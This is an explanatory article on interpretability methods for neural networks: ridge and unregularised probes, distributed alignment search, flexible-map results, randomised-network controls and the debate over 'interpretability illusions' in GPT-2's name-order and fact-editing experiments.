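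In a finite sample, though, chance covariance is larger for components with higher variance. The highest variance of any component in layer 8 is 25,570, so that component's chance covariance would typically be about 1.8, three times the real covariance in the example. This may be why too large a penalty also does harm in Llama-2-7B. As Emneby and colleagues increased $\lambda$, the ridge direction turned steadily towards the DAS direction and the intervention loss fell, but beyond the best value both trends reversed. The best ridge direction gives little weight to the highest-variance component.

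Their measurements support this account. They used half the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to estimate each component's covariance with birth year. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the estimate was within three standard errors of zero, which chance could easily explain. The other 120 fell outside that range. Chance would produce only about 11, so a minority of components do carry information about birth years.

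The unregularised probe puts most of its weight on components that barely affect the output when swapped one by one. These components might still have an effect in combination, so DAS was used to search within the 100 components the probe weights most heavily, which hold 34.8% of its squared weight. It found no direction there that changed the output.

These tests cannot show whether the unregularised direction is disconnected or dormant. Readings along it have a variance of 0.021, so two people's readings typically differ by about 0.2, compared with 2.8 along the ridge direction. A swap therefore moves the activation about a fourteenth as far, and its effect would be small even if later layers responded equally strongly to both directions. Moving the activation equally far along both would distinguish the two possibilities. The DAS search does not, because it also copied only the small differences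 that occur between real inputs.

### Predictions on new data

The standard safeguard against chance correlations is to test a probe on data it has not seen. Emneby and colleagues refitted the probes on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The unregularised probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In this case, held-out testing would have led a researcher to prefer the ridge probe.

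The gap between the training loss and the loss on new data is about what chance fitting would produce. Under standard formulas for least squares, which assume normally distributed data, the training loss is the best possible linear probe's loss multiplied by $1 - D/n$, and the loss on new data is the best possible loss divided by the same factor, where $D$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of training prompts. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 training prompts, the factor is 0.36. A training loss of 0.05 then implies a best possible loss of about 0.14 and a loss on new data of about 0.39, close to the 0.38 that the team measured. By the same formulas, an unregularised probe trained on far more prompts would approach a loss of 0.14 and predict held-out birth years better than this ridge probe, whether or not swaps along its direction worked.

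The study's other experiment addresses this possibility in a network for which data are effectively unlimited. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of three symbols produced by a hidden Markov model. The Markov model, called Mess3, moves at random between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. One of its parameters sets how strongly each state favours its own symbol, and another controls the moves between states (*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, 2025).

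An ideal predictor of the next symbol tracks a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Shai and colleagues used unregularised regression to read the belief state from the network's 64-entry activations. Even when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs and checked it on the other 80%, the readings reproduced the fractal pattern that the theory predicts. They did not test whether the directions they found affect the output.

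Emneby and colleagues ran the trained network on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols and weighted each by its probability, so there is no sampling error. They also knew the right answer after each intervention, because each belief state implies exact probabilities for the next symbol.

The interventions on this network were steering edits and did not copy a value from a source run. The team chose a new belief state, made the smallest change to the activation that would make the probe read that state, and compared the network's output with the probabilities that the new belief implies. They used a grid of 496 target beliefs spread over the range of possible beliefs. The network's belief states form a fractal, so some of these targets may lie in its gaps. The procedure resembles adding a vector, except that the probe's scale fixes the strength.

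The unregularised probe read the belief states with a loss of 0.000095, about 42 times lower than the ridge probe's 0.0040. Yet its intervention loss was 0.214, compared with 0.00195 for the ridge probe and 0.00188 for DAS. Its subspace was at 89.8° to the one DAS found, while the ridge probe's was at 28.9°. On held-out data, the unregularised probe's loss was still about 11 times lower than the ridge probe's (0.00043 against 0.0049), so choosing between them by held-out accuracy would have selected the unregularised probe, even though steering with it had almost no effect.

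A single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues leave open why such low-variance components covary with the belief state. Variation this small could be mostly rounding error in the network's arithmetic. Whatever its source, the problem does not depend on having too little data, because dividing by a tiny variance inflates any covariance, including one that holds across the entire dataset.

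### Weights that cancel noise

A related problem arises in decoding brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that an optimal decoder can put large weights on channels that contain no trace of the signal. In their simplest example, the first channel records the signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the decoder's weights are 1 and −1. More data would not remove the weight on the second channel, because it cancels the distractor.

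Haufe and colleagues recommend interpreting a different vector, the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single target and a least-squares decoder, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target. A ridge probe's direction approaches that of the pattern as the penalty becomes very large. In the example, the pattern correctly has a zero for the second channel.

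Haufe and colleagues compared classifier weights with estimated patterns in a simulation with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and a penalty on squared weights raised this to 0.76. The estimated patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. Although the penalty helped, they warn that regularisation does not make a decoder's weights interpretable, because its effect depends on how the noise is correlated across channels.

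The later layers of a neural network need not use either the probe direction or the pattern. Suppose the two channels are entries of an activation, and the source exceeds the base by 2 in the signal and by 6 in the distractor. A swap along the probe direction (1, −1) raises the first entry by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If later layers also subtract the second entry from the first, their result rises by 2, which matches the change in the signal. If they read only the first entry, it rises by 1, half that change. A swap along the pattern raises the first entry by 8, so layers that subtract would produce a change four times too large. The activations have the same statistics whether later layers subtract or read only the first entry, so no method of fitting a probe to them can distinguish the two cases. An experimenter can distinguish them by intervening, which Haufe and colleagues could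 not do with their recordings.

### How much the ridge probe controls

Even the better directions only partly control the birth year. If every swap moved the expected decade the same fraction of the way to the source's decade, a loss of 7.07 would mean moving it about 28% of the way, and DAS's loss of 6.42 would mean about 32%. Emneby and colleagues give no figure for patching the whole state at the same place, so it is unclear how much more control any direction there could have given.

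Halving the loss is also limited evidence of a successful swap, because erasing the base's decade could have the same effect. If the base and source are independent and the model's answers are accurate, the loss without a swap is twice the variance of the decades. If the intervention only erased the base's decade, so that the model always answered with the average, the loss would equal the variance. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because a typical movement of 2.8 along the ridge direction is small compared with the standard deviation of 160 in the highest-variance component. Testing random pushes of the same length would have ruled it out more firmly.

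Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and keeping the one whose interventions work best. This requires pairs of inputs with known correct outputs, which a researcher could use to train DAS instead. However, the ridge probe's readings explain 75% of the variation in birth years, compared with 31% for readings along the DAS direction. Emneby and colleagues chose and scored the penalties without a separate test set, but with only about a dozen candidates, this is unlikely to explain the agreement with DAS.

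*RAPTOR* (2026) chooses its ridge penalty only by how well the probe predicts on validation data, then adds the probe's direction to a model's activations. Like most probes in practice, its probes are logistic, meaning they predict a category instead of a number. The derivation above covers only numerical targets. Haufe and colleagues did use logistic classifiers in their simulation, and the unregularised weights were the furthest from the true pattern there too, but nobody could test those weights by intervention.

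Probe directions can steer other networks well. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) probed a network that compresses molecules into 256 numbers and reconstructs them. Moving along the probes' directions reliably changed six chemical properties of the reconstructed molecules. The team had about 635,000 training molecules, or about 2,500 per dimension, so chance covariance would have been a much smaller problem than in Llama-2-7B, which had only about two prompts per dimension.

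For language models, the evidence that a penalty turns an inert probe direction into a usable one still comes from one model and one property. That experiment also tested only the model's output for decade of birth. If Llama-2-7B uses the same directions for different kinds of numbers, as Heinzerling and Inui suspect, the same swap might also have changed its answers about when a person died.

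## A network that judges equality

The direction that worked best in the birth-year experiment came from distributed alignment search (DAS). Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) and tested it on a network that compares pairs of objects.

The network takes four objects $(w, x, y, z)$ as input. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, that is, if $(w = x) = (y = z)$. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. Each object is a random vector, and the network has three layers of 16 or 32 neurons. After training on 1.92 million examples, it correctly answered every example in a test set made of new objects.

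The natural way to solve the task is to judge whether the two items in each pair are equal, then compare the two judgements. The hypothesised algorithm therefore has two intermediate variables, one for the left pair and one for the right. The table shows what should happen if only the left judgement for the base (A, A, B, C) is replaced with the one from the source (D, E, F, F).

| | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
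|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | yes | no | False |
| Source (D, E, F, F) | no | yes | False |
| Base with the source's left judgement | no | no | True |

Both inputs have the answer False, but the predicted answer after the swap is True. Copying a whole layer from the source would give the source's answer, False. To get True, the swap has to copy the left judgement from the source and leave the right one unchanged.

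### Learning the rotation

A network need not represent a judgement in a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input be (1, 1), so the hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to True. Swapping only the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays False. Along the direction (0.94, 0.34), however, the base has the value 0 and the source has the value 1. Swapping along this direction gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes True.

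In this example, the direction follows from the weights. DAS searches for it when nobody knows it in advance:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and a number $k$ of coordinates for the variable. The search starts from an arbitrary orthogonal matrix $R$, whose rows $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are perpendicular unit vectors.
2. The network runs on the base and the source, and DAS multiplies both activations by $R$. Each entry of the result is a reading along one row.
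3. DAS replaces the first $k$ readings of the base with those of the source.
4. It multiplies the result by the inverse of $R$ to return to the original neurons, and the later layers compute an output from there.
5. It compares this output with the algorithm's prediction. The loss is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. If the network gives True a probability of 0.2 in the example above, the loss is 1.61, and at 0.9 it is 0.11.
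6. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the average loss and keeps it orthogonal. The network's own weights stay fixed. The procedure then repeats with new pairs.

The swapped activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i \cdot h_{\text{source}} - r_i \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, r_i .$$

With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary swap along $v = r_1$. With two variables, the next $k$ rows belong to the right-hand judgement, and some training examples replace both judgements at once, each from a different source. Only the subspace the rows span matters, because rotating the rows within it leaves the swap unchanged. Finding two dimensions among 512 therefore takes about 1,024 numbers instead of the 262,144 in a full matrix.

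A probe for the left judgement would be trained on activations labelled "equal" or "unequal", without using the network's answers. DAS uses those labels only to work out which answer each swap should produce. It then optimises for those answers, which leads the search away from inert directions. But researchers then cite the same outcome as evidence, so the optimisation can favour directions that exaggerate the effect. DAS also needs a hypothesis that specifies the right output for every swap, and the researcher has to choose the layer and the size of the subspace (though a later version, Boundless DAS, learns the size).

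### Directions compared with neurons

Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with two methods that swap individual neurons. One method searched through groups of adjacent neurons. The other converted the learned rotation into the nearest assignment of whole neurons to variables. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm with both judgements. The DAS rows are for the network with 16 neurons per layer.

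| What the swap replaces | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 direction per judgement | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 2 directions per judgement | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 8 directions per judgement | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Best group of adjacent neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons nearest to the learned directions | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The two answers were equally common in the data, so always giving the same answer would score 0.50. The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. Overfitting can hardly explain the result in the first layer, though, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters and there were 640,000 training pairs.

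With eight directions per judgement, the two subspaces fill the first layer, splitting it into one half that controls the left judgement and one that controls the right. No tested group of neurons came close to this level of control. But the search missed at least one better group. The neurons nearest to the learned directions scored 0.73, while the best group the search found scored 0.60. The best possible group may score higher still.

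The team also tested an algorithm that stores the first object and makes all comparisons at the end. It solves the task equally well, but DAS found no subspace for it in any layer, with an IIA of at most 0.55. They then searched for the first object inside the subspace for the left judgement, did not find it, and concluded that the network stores an abstract judgement of equality. This second search adds little, because the search of the whole layer had already failed.

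The same check had the opposite result in BERT. Geiger and colleagues trained it on the sentences from their 2020 study, in which the premise and the hypothesis differ in one noun. At layer 9, DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two nouns with an IIA of 1.00. But after a second rotation within that subspace, they could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace stored the two words rather than their relation, which later layers could still compute by comparing them. A perfect IIA for a relation thus doesn't show that the network has already computed it by that layer.

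### Maps that fit any network

DAS uses a rotation, but the theory behind it allows any reversible map from activations to new coordinates. The swap itself works as before. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, a perfect one exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
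- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and leave one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map like a lookup table. Since the inputs are countable, so are the activations they produce, and the map can give each activation a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the activation. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine the algorithm's output, so the reverse map can send the mixed code to any activation that leads the network to the same output. For the base (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F), any activation that leads to True will do. This works even if the network never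 computes equality for the two pairs separately. The proof sends new combinations to activations that no input produces, so it depends entirely on off-distribution states.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited examples, or that it would work on new ones. It also doesn't apply to an untrained network, which cannot solve the task. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested learned maps, using a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. In a trained equality network with 16 neurons per layer, the IIA of rotations again fell sharply by the third layer, but the flexible map scored almost perfectly in all three layers. In an untrained network, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

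They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised variable was the order of the names, which determines who receives the mango. In untrained models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the flexible map reached an IIA of 100%. It also worked, though less well, in the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The scores for rotations followed the model's accuracy more closely and were nearly perfect only when training was complete.

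Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on examples they had not used to fit the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised the training pairs. A flexible map can perform part of the computation itself, for instance by detecting the order of the names and then moving the activation to a value that makes the network give the desired answer. But the IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences. The map had learned something specific to the training names, so Sutter and colleagues suggest giving more weight to generalisation when judging such results.

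### Random networks as a control

Geiger and colleagues had already tried DAS on untrained equality networks, whose accuracy is at chance. With small hidden layers, no rotation could raise the IIA, but it did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They present the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but the increase shows that DAS can exploit some random structure in a very wide layer. This is probably because some of the many random neurons respond differently to equal and unequal pairs by chance, and a rotation can combine them.

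*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning this comparison into a standard statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A common analysis, with no correction for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that appeared to predict the people's emotions. To guard against similar errors in neural networks, a researcher would repeat the full analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and calculate

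$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real network}}{B + 1}.$$

For DAS, the score would be the IIA, and the search for a rotation would be repeated for each copy. With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a flexible map scored 100% on the trained network and on all 20 copies, $p$ would be 21/21 = 1, so the perfect score would not be evidence that training had produced the hypothesised algorithm.

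The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* apply the test to probes, not swaps. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing in every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. Instead of randomising every weight, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers to test what that block contributes, or use a partly trained network to find out when in training the result first appears.

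Even when a trained network outscores all its random copies, several explanations may fit it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a high IIA for one explanation doesn't rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one. It also criticises reporting IIA as a single number, since the result depends on a limited sample of pairs and often on a search with random starting points.

### What a single direction can and cannot fake

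The theorem does not extend to swaps along a single direction. A direction in a 16-entry activation has 15 free parameters, far too few for a lookup table, and a swap along it can only copy a reading that the network has already produced. This is a serious restriction in the equality task because, if $w$ and $x$ come from the same distribution, any weighted sum of their entries has the same average whether or not the two objects are equal. A linear reading of the input therefore can't reliably separate equal from unequal pairs, so the network's first layer must do the nonlinear part of the comparison. This makes the IIA of 0.88 with one direction per judgement good evidence that the trained layer computes something close to the two judgements.

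The evidence is weaker in larger models. A direction in Llama-2-7B has 4,095 free parameters, so a study with only a few hundred pairs could easily overfit. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes gave a higher IIA than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can compute part of the answer itself. Swaps along a learned direction therefore still need to be checked on randomised networks and on test inputs with new content, but they are much less likely to give a false success than swaps that use a flexible map.

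A search restricted to directions can miss a concept that the network uses but encodes nonlinearly. In the third layer of the equality network, rotations score near chance and flexible maps score almost perfectly. The layer may still hold the two judgements in a form that no rotation can separate, or the flexible map may be computing them itself. IIA alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, which is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper. They find it intuitive that the linear results in Pythia are more meaningful, since these follow the model's accuracy as it learns, but acknowledge having no formal justification for this.

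### Matching the whole output

Changing the target of DAS is another way to make it harder to satisfy. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Concept DAS, a variant for steering language models. It uses the same swap along a single direction, but trains the direction to reproduce the model's normal output on the source prompt across the entire vocabulary, rather than to maximise the probability of one answer. It also trains the reverse swap, in which copying the base's reading into the source run should reproduce the output on the base prompt.

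The difference matters when a swap overshoots. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 on the source prompt, and a swap raises that answer's probability to 0.99 on the base prompt. Ordinary DAS rewards the excess, because its loss falls from 0.36 to 0.01 as the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.99. Concept DAS treats the excess as an error, because it measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With only two possible answers, the divergence here would be about 0.10. Bao and colleagues expect this training to make off-distribution states less likely, since the swapped readings come from the model's own activations.

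This target works for pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, because the output on the source prompt is then the correct result of the swap. It would fail for the equality pair above, where both inputs produce False and the correct result of the swap is True. Concept DAS can therefore find a direction that controls a concept, but it cannot replace DAS as a test of a multi-step algorithm.

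In two case studies on safety-related behaviour, Concept DAS changed the behaviour while the models largely kept their general abilities. Its results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, were mixed. In a 9-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.99 at layer 20 and 0.52 at layer 31, while RePS, a method trained on preferences, scored 0.89 and 0.62. Prompting the model scored about 1.07. Concept DAS needed a tuned steering strength to reach its scores, and with the strength fixed at 1 it scored 0.24 and 0.12 at those layers.

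## Name order in GPT-2

Even a swap along a single direction can change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this works in a network with three hidden units. They then describe what they consider a real case, using a direction that DAS found in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Several of the researchers who developed DAS dispute that interpretation.

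### Three hidden units

The small network takes a number $x$ and computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$. Its output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second unit has an output weight of 2, but it is dormant because its input weight is zero, which makes it 0 for every input. Only the third unit both varies and affects the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, swapping the third unit gives the state $(1, 0, 3)$ and the output 3.

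A swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives the output 3, even though $v$ leaves out the third unit. The reading is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the base state (1, 0, 1) and $3/\sqrt{2}$ for the source state (3, 0, 3). The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ to the base. The new state is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

This works for every pair of inputs. Swapping from $x'$ into $x$ gives the state

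$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The direction would thus have an IIA of 100%. Yet the third unit, which normally carries the number to the output, still holds the base's value. The output changed because the second unit moved away from 0, which no input can make it do, so (2, 1, 1) is an off-distribution state. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the swap has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not reveal the problem.

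### One disconnected part and one dormant part

The first-order effect of a swap, $(v \cdot w)(v \cdot \Delta)$, needs both a response from later computation and a difference between the inputs, but these can come from different parts of $v$. Let $d$ be a disconnected unit vector, so that $d \cdot w = 0$, and let $m$ be a dormant unit vector perpendicular to it, so that $m \cdot \Delta = 0$. For a mixture $v = d\cos\alpha + m\sin\alpha$,

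$$v \cdot \Delta = \cos\alpha\,(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad v \cdot w = \sin\alpha\,(m \cdot w),$$

and the effect is

$$\sin\alpha\cos\alpha\,(d \cdot \Delta)(m \cdot w).$$

Swapping along either part alone ($\alpha = 0°$ or $90°$) has no effect on the output. When $v$ mixes the two, the inputs have different readings along $v$ because they differ along $d$, so the swap moves the activation along all of $v$, including its dormant part.

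The product $\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$ is largest at 45°, where it equals ½, so the strongest mixture has equal parts, as Makelov and colleagues prove. In the small network, $d \cdot \Delta = 2$ and $m \cdot w = 2$, so the effect is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, the whole distance from 1 to 3. A mixture at 30° still has 87% of the maximum effect, so the parts need not be exactly equal. DAS optimizes a direction only for its effect on the output, so its objective doesn't penalize such mixtures.

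The sum rule gives another description of the same network. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of +2, the perpendicular direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of −2, and the third unit has an effect of +2. On natural inputs, the first two effects always cancel. The swap changes the reading along only one of these two directions, so their effects no longer cancel. One could say either that the swap opens a dormant pathway or that it separates two active pathways that normally cancel, and the dispute over GPT-2 is largely about which description to use.

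### The signal for name order

The experiment uses the indirect object identification task. In a typical sentence, the opening clause introduces Mary and John, John then gives something away, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. GPT-2 Small should complete it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model solves this task, mainly through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions.

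According to their analysis, the model finds the name that occurs twice and predicts the other one. At the last position, four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. This signal shifts the attention of heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, away from the repeated name and towards the other one, which they copy to the last position.

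Makelov and colleagues paired sentences that differ only in the order of the names. The base might be "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source would be the same text with "John and Mary" at the start. The correct answer to both is "Mary". The signal turns attention away from the second name in the base and away from the first name in the source. Copying only this signal from the source into the base should therefore turn attention away from the base's first name, Mary, and make the model answer "John". As in the addition and equality examples, the predicted answer differs from the answers to both inputs.

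The total effect can't be used as a reference value here, because replacing the entire input leaves the correct answer unchanged. The team instead measured how far a swap reduces the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", as a percentage of its original value. At 0% the difference is unchanged, at 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% "John" is more likely. Before any swap, the logit difference averages about 3.3, which makes "Mary" about 27 times as likely as "John".

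### Directions in two places

The team used DAS to learn one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another inside that layer's MLP, both at the last token. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. In GPT-2 Small, it expands the residual stream's 768 entries into 3,072 hidden entries, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to get 768 entries again, and adds these to the stream. Both locations lie between the heads that write the signal and the name movers that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

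For comparison, the team also calculated a gradient direction without DAS. This is the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other.

The table gives results for test sentences whose names, objects, places and wording did not appear in training. For the two learned directions, it also gives results for swapping only the part that later computation reads (the connected part) and for swapping only the rest.

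| What the swap replaces | Fall in the logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Full MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
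| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Swapping the full MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in "Mary", but swapping along one direction inside it cut the logit difference by nearly half. Most of that effect disappeared when the team removed the direction's disconnected part, although a disconnected part can't affect the output by itself. We would expect this pattern from the three-unit network. The residual direction lost much less of its effect when the team removed its disconnected part.

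Swapping the full residual stream can produce "John" because, at this stage, the last position holds the signal but not yet the name. The name movers then copy the name from earlier positions, which keep the base's word order.

### How to check for a disconnected part

Makelov and colleagues' check works for any direction in the hidden activation of an MLP. It relies on the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$, the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the input dimensions. Changing the hidden activation within the null space can't affect the output, because the activation reaches the rest of the network only through $W_{\text{out}}$.

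1. Measure the effect of the swap along the unit vector $v$ on test pairs.
2. Calculate the connected part, $v_{\text{row}} = W_{\text{out}}^{+} W_{\text{out}}\, v$, where $W_{\text{out}}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix (a standard function in numerical software). The remainder, $v_{\text{null}} = v - v_{\text{row}}$, is the disconnected part.
3. Rescale both parts to length 1 and repeat the swap along each. The swap along the disconnected part should have no effect, which also tests the code. If the connected part keeps most of the original effect, the direction doesn't depend on the null space. If it loses most of the effect, the disconnected part was supplying the difference between the inputs.
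4. Compare how well the readings along each part separate the two kinds of input. A dormant part should hardly separate them.
5. Swap the full hidden activation, to see what the MLP transmits when all its parts change together.

The learned MLP direction had a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a connected part of length 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the derivation predicts. The disconnected part separated the two name orders much better than the connected part did. The MLP's output along the gradient direction differed only weakly between the two name orders before the swap, but differed strongly and in the opposite direction afterward.

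This check is harder to apply to the residual stream, because the later layers together read all of it. The team therefore counted a direction as connected only if three of the name mover heads read it. Together, these heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions. The learned direction has 91% of its length in that space, compared with about 50% for a random direction. The part outside that space isn't truly disconnected, since other heads may read it, and swapping along that part alone still reduced the logit difference by 13.9%.

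Other evidence for the residual direction is stronger. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction is 0.78, while that of random directions would be about 0.03. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified were the only ones whose output along the direction differed between the two name orders. No earlier component's contribution at the last position can bypass a swap in the residual stream.

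Even the residual direction had a larger effect than patching the full residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this kind of excess to the objective that DAS optimises. Exceeding the effect of the full state therefore doesn't by itself distinguish the MLP direction from the residual one.

### Why the MLP has such a direction

Makelov and colleagues expect to find similar directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. A dormant direction should exist because $W_{\text{out}}$ can produce any vector in the residual stream, including the one the later heads respond to. A disconnected direction that separates the inputs should exist because the MLP receives the signal from the residual stream, and the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ is large enough to retain a trace of it. In tests on ordinary text, linear regressions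 on the hidden activations predicted the residual stream's projections onto random directions, explaining 71% of their variance on average.

If this is right, the direction depends more on where the MLP sits than on what it has learned. To test this, the team made a copy of the MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the original's. They trained DAS on the copy's hidden activation and added the change caused by the swap to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one DAS had found in the trained MLP. The MLP direction therefore fails the kind of randomised control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later recommended.

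A single direction might be too small to hold the MLP's version of the signal, so the team also learned 100-dimensional subspaces. In the MLP, the swap reduced the logit difference by 62%, with an IIA of 13%. They then split each of the 100 directions into its connected and disconnected parts and swapped all 200 parts together, so that differences in the disconnected parts could no longer move the activation along the connected ones. The reduction fell to 17% and the IIA to 2%. In the residual stream, the same procedure hardly changed the reduction (190% before, 200% after).

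### Changing facts

Makelov and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on the larger GPT-2 XL, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained DAS to find a direction in the MLP activations where swapping in the value from the other fact's prompt would change the answer, for instance to "Rome". Many of these swaps changed the answer. The effect disappeared when the team removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the full MLP activation had a negligible effect.

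These swaps have a close mathematical link to fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer. An editing method called ROME replaces $W_{\text{out}}$ in one layer with $W_{\text{out}} + ab^{\top}$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. The edit changes the MLP's output by $(b \cdot h)\,a$, while a swap changes it by $(v \cdot \Delta)\,W_{\text{out}}v$. The two changes are identical at the chosen token if

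$$a = (v \cdot \Delta)\,W_{\text{out}}v \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \cdot h_{\text{base}} = 1.$$

So for every successful swap of this kind, there is a weight edit that has the same effect at that token. The edit also acts on all other tokens, but in the team's tests this made little difference to the answers.

The link also holds approximately in the other direction. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits with an intervention along one vector (not restricted to length 1). Removing the vector's disconnected part eliminated almost all of the effect. This could explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues consider it acceptable for an edit to use a dormant pathway, since the purpose of editing is to change the model. However, a successful edit doesn't show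 that the fact was stored in that layer.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the definition of an illusion and the experiments. They apply the null-space check to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct direction. The vector (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives an output of 5. Using only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8, so only 20% of the original effect remains, and the check would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

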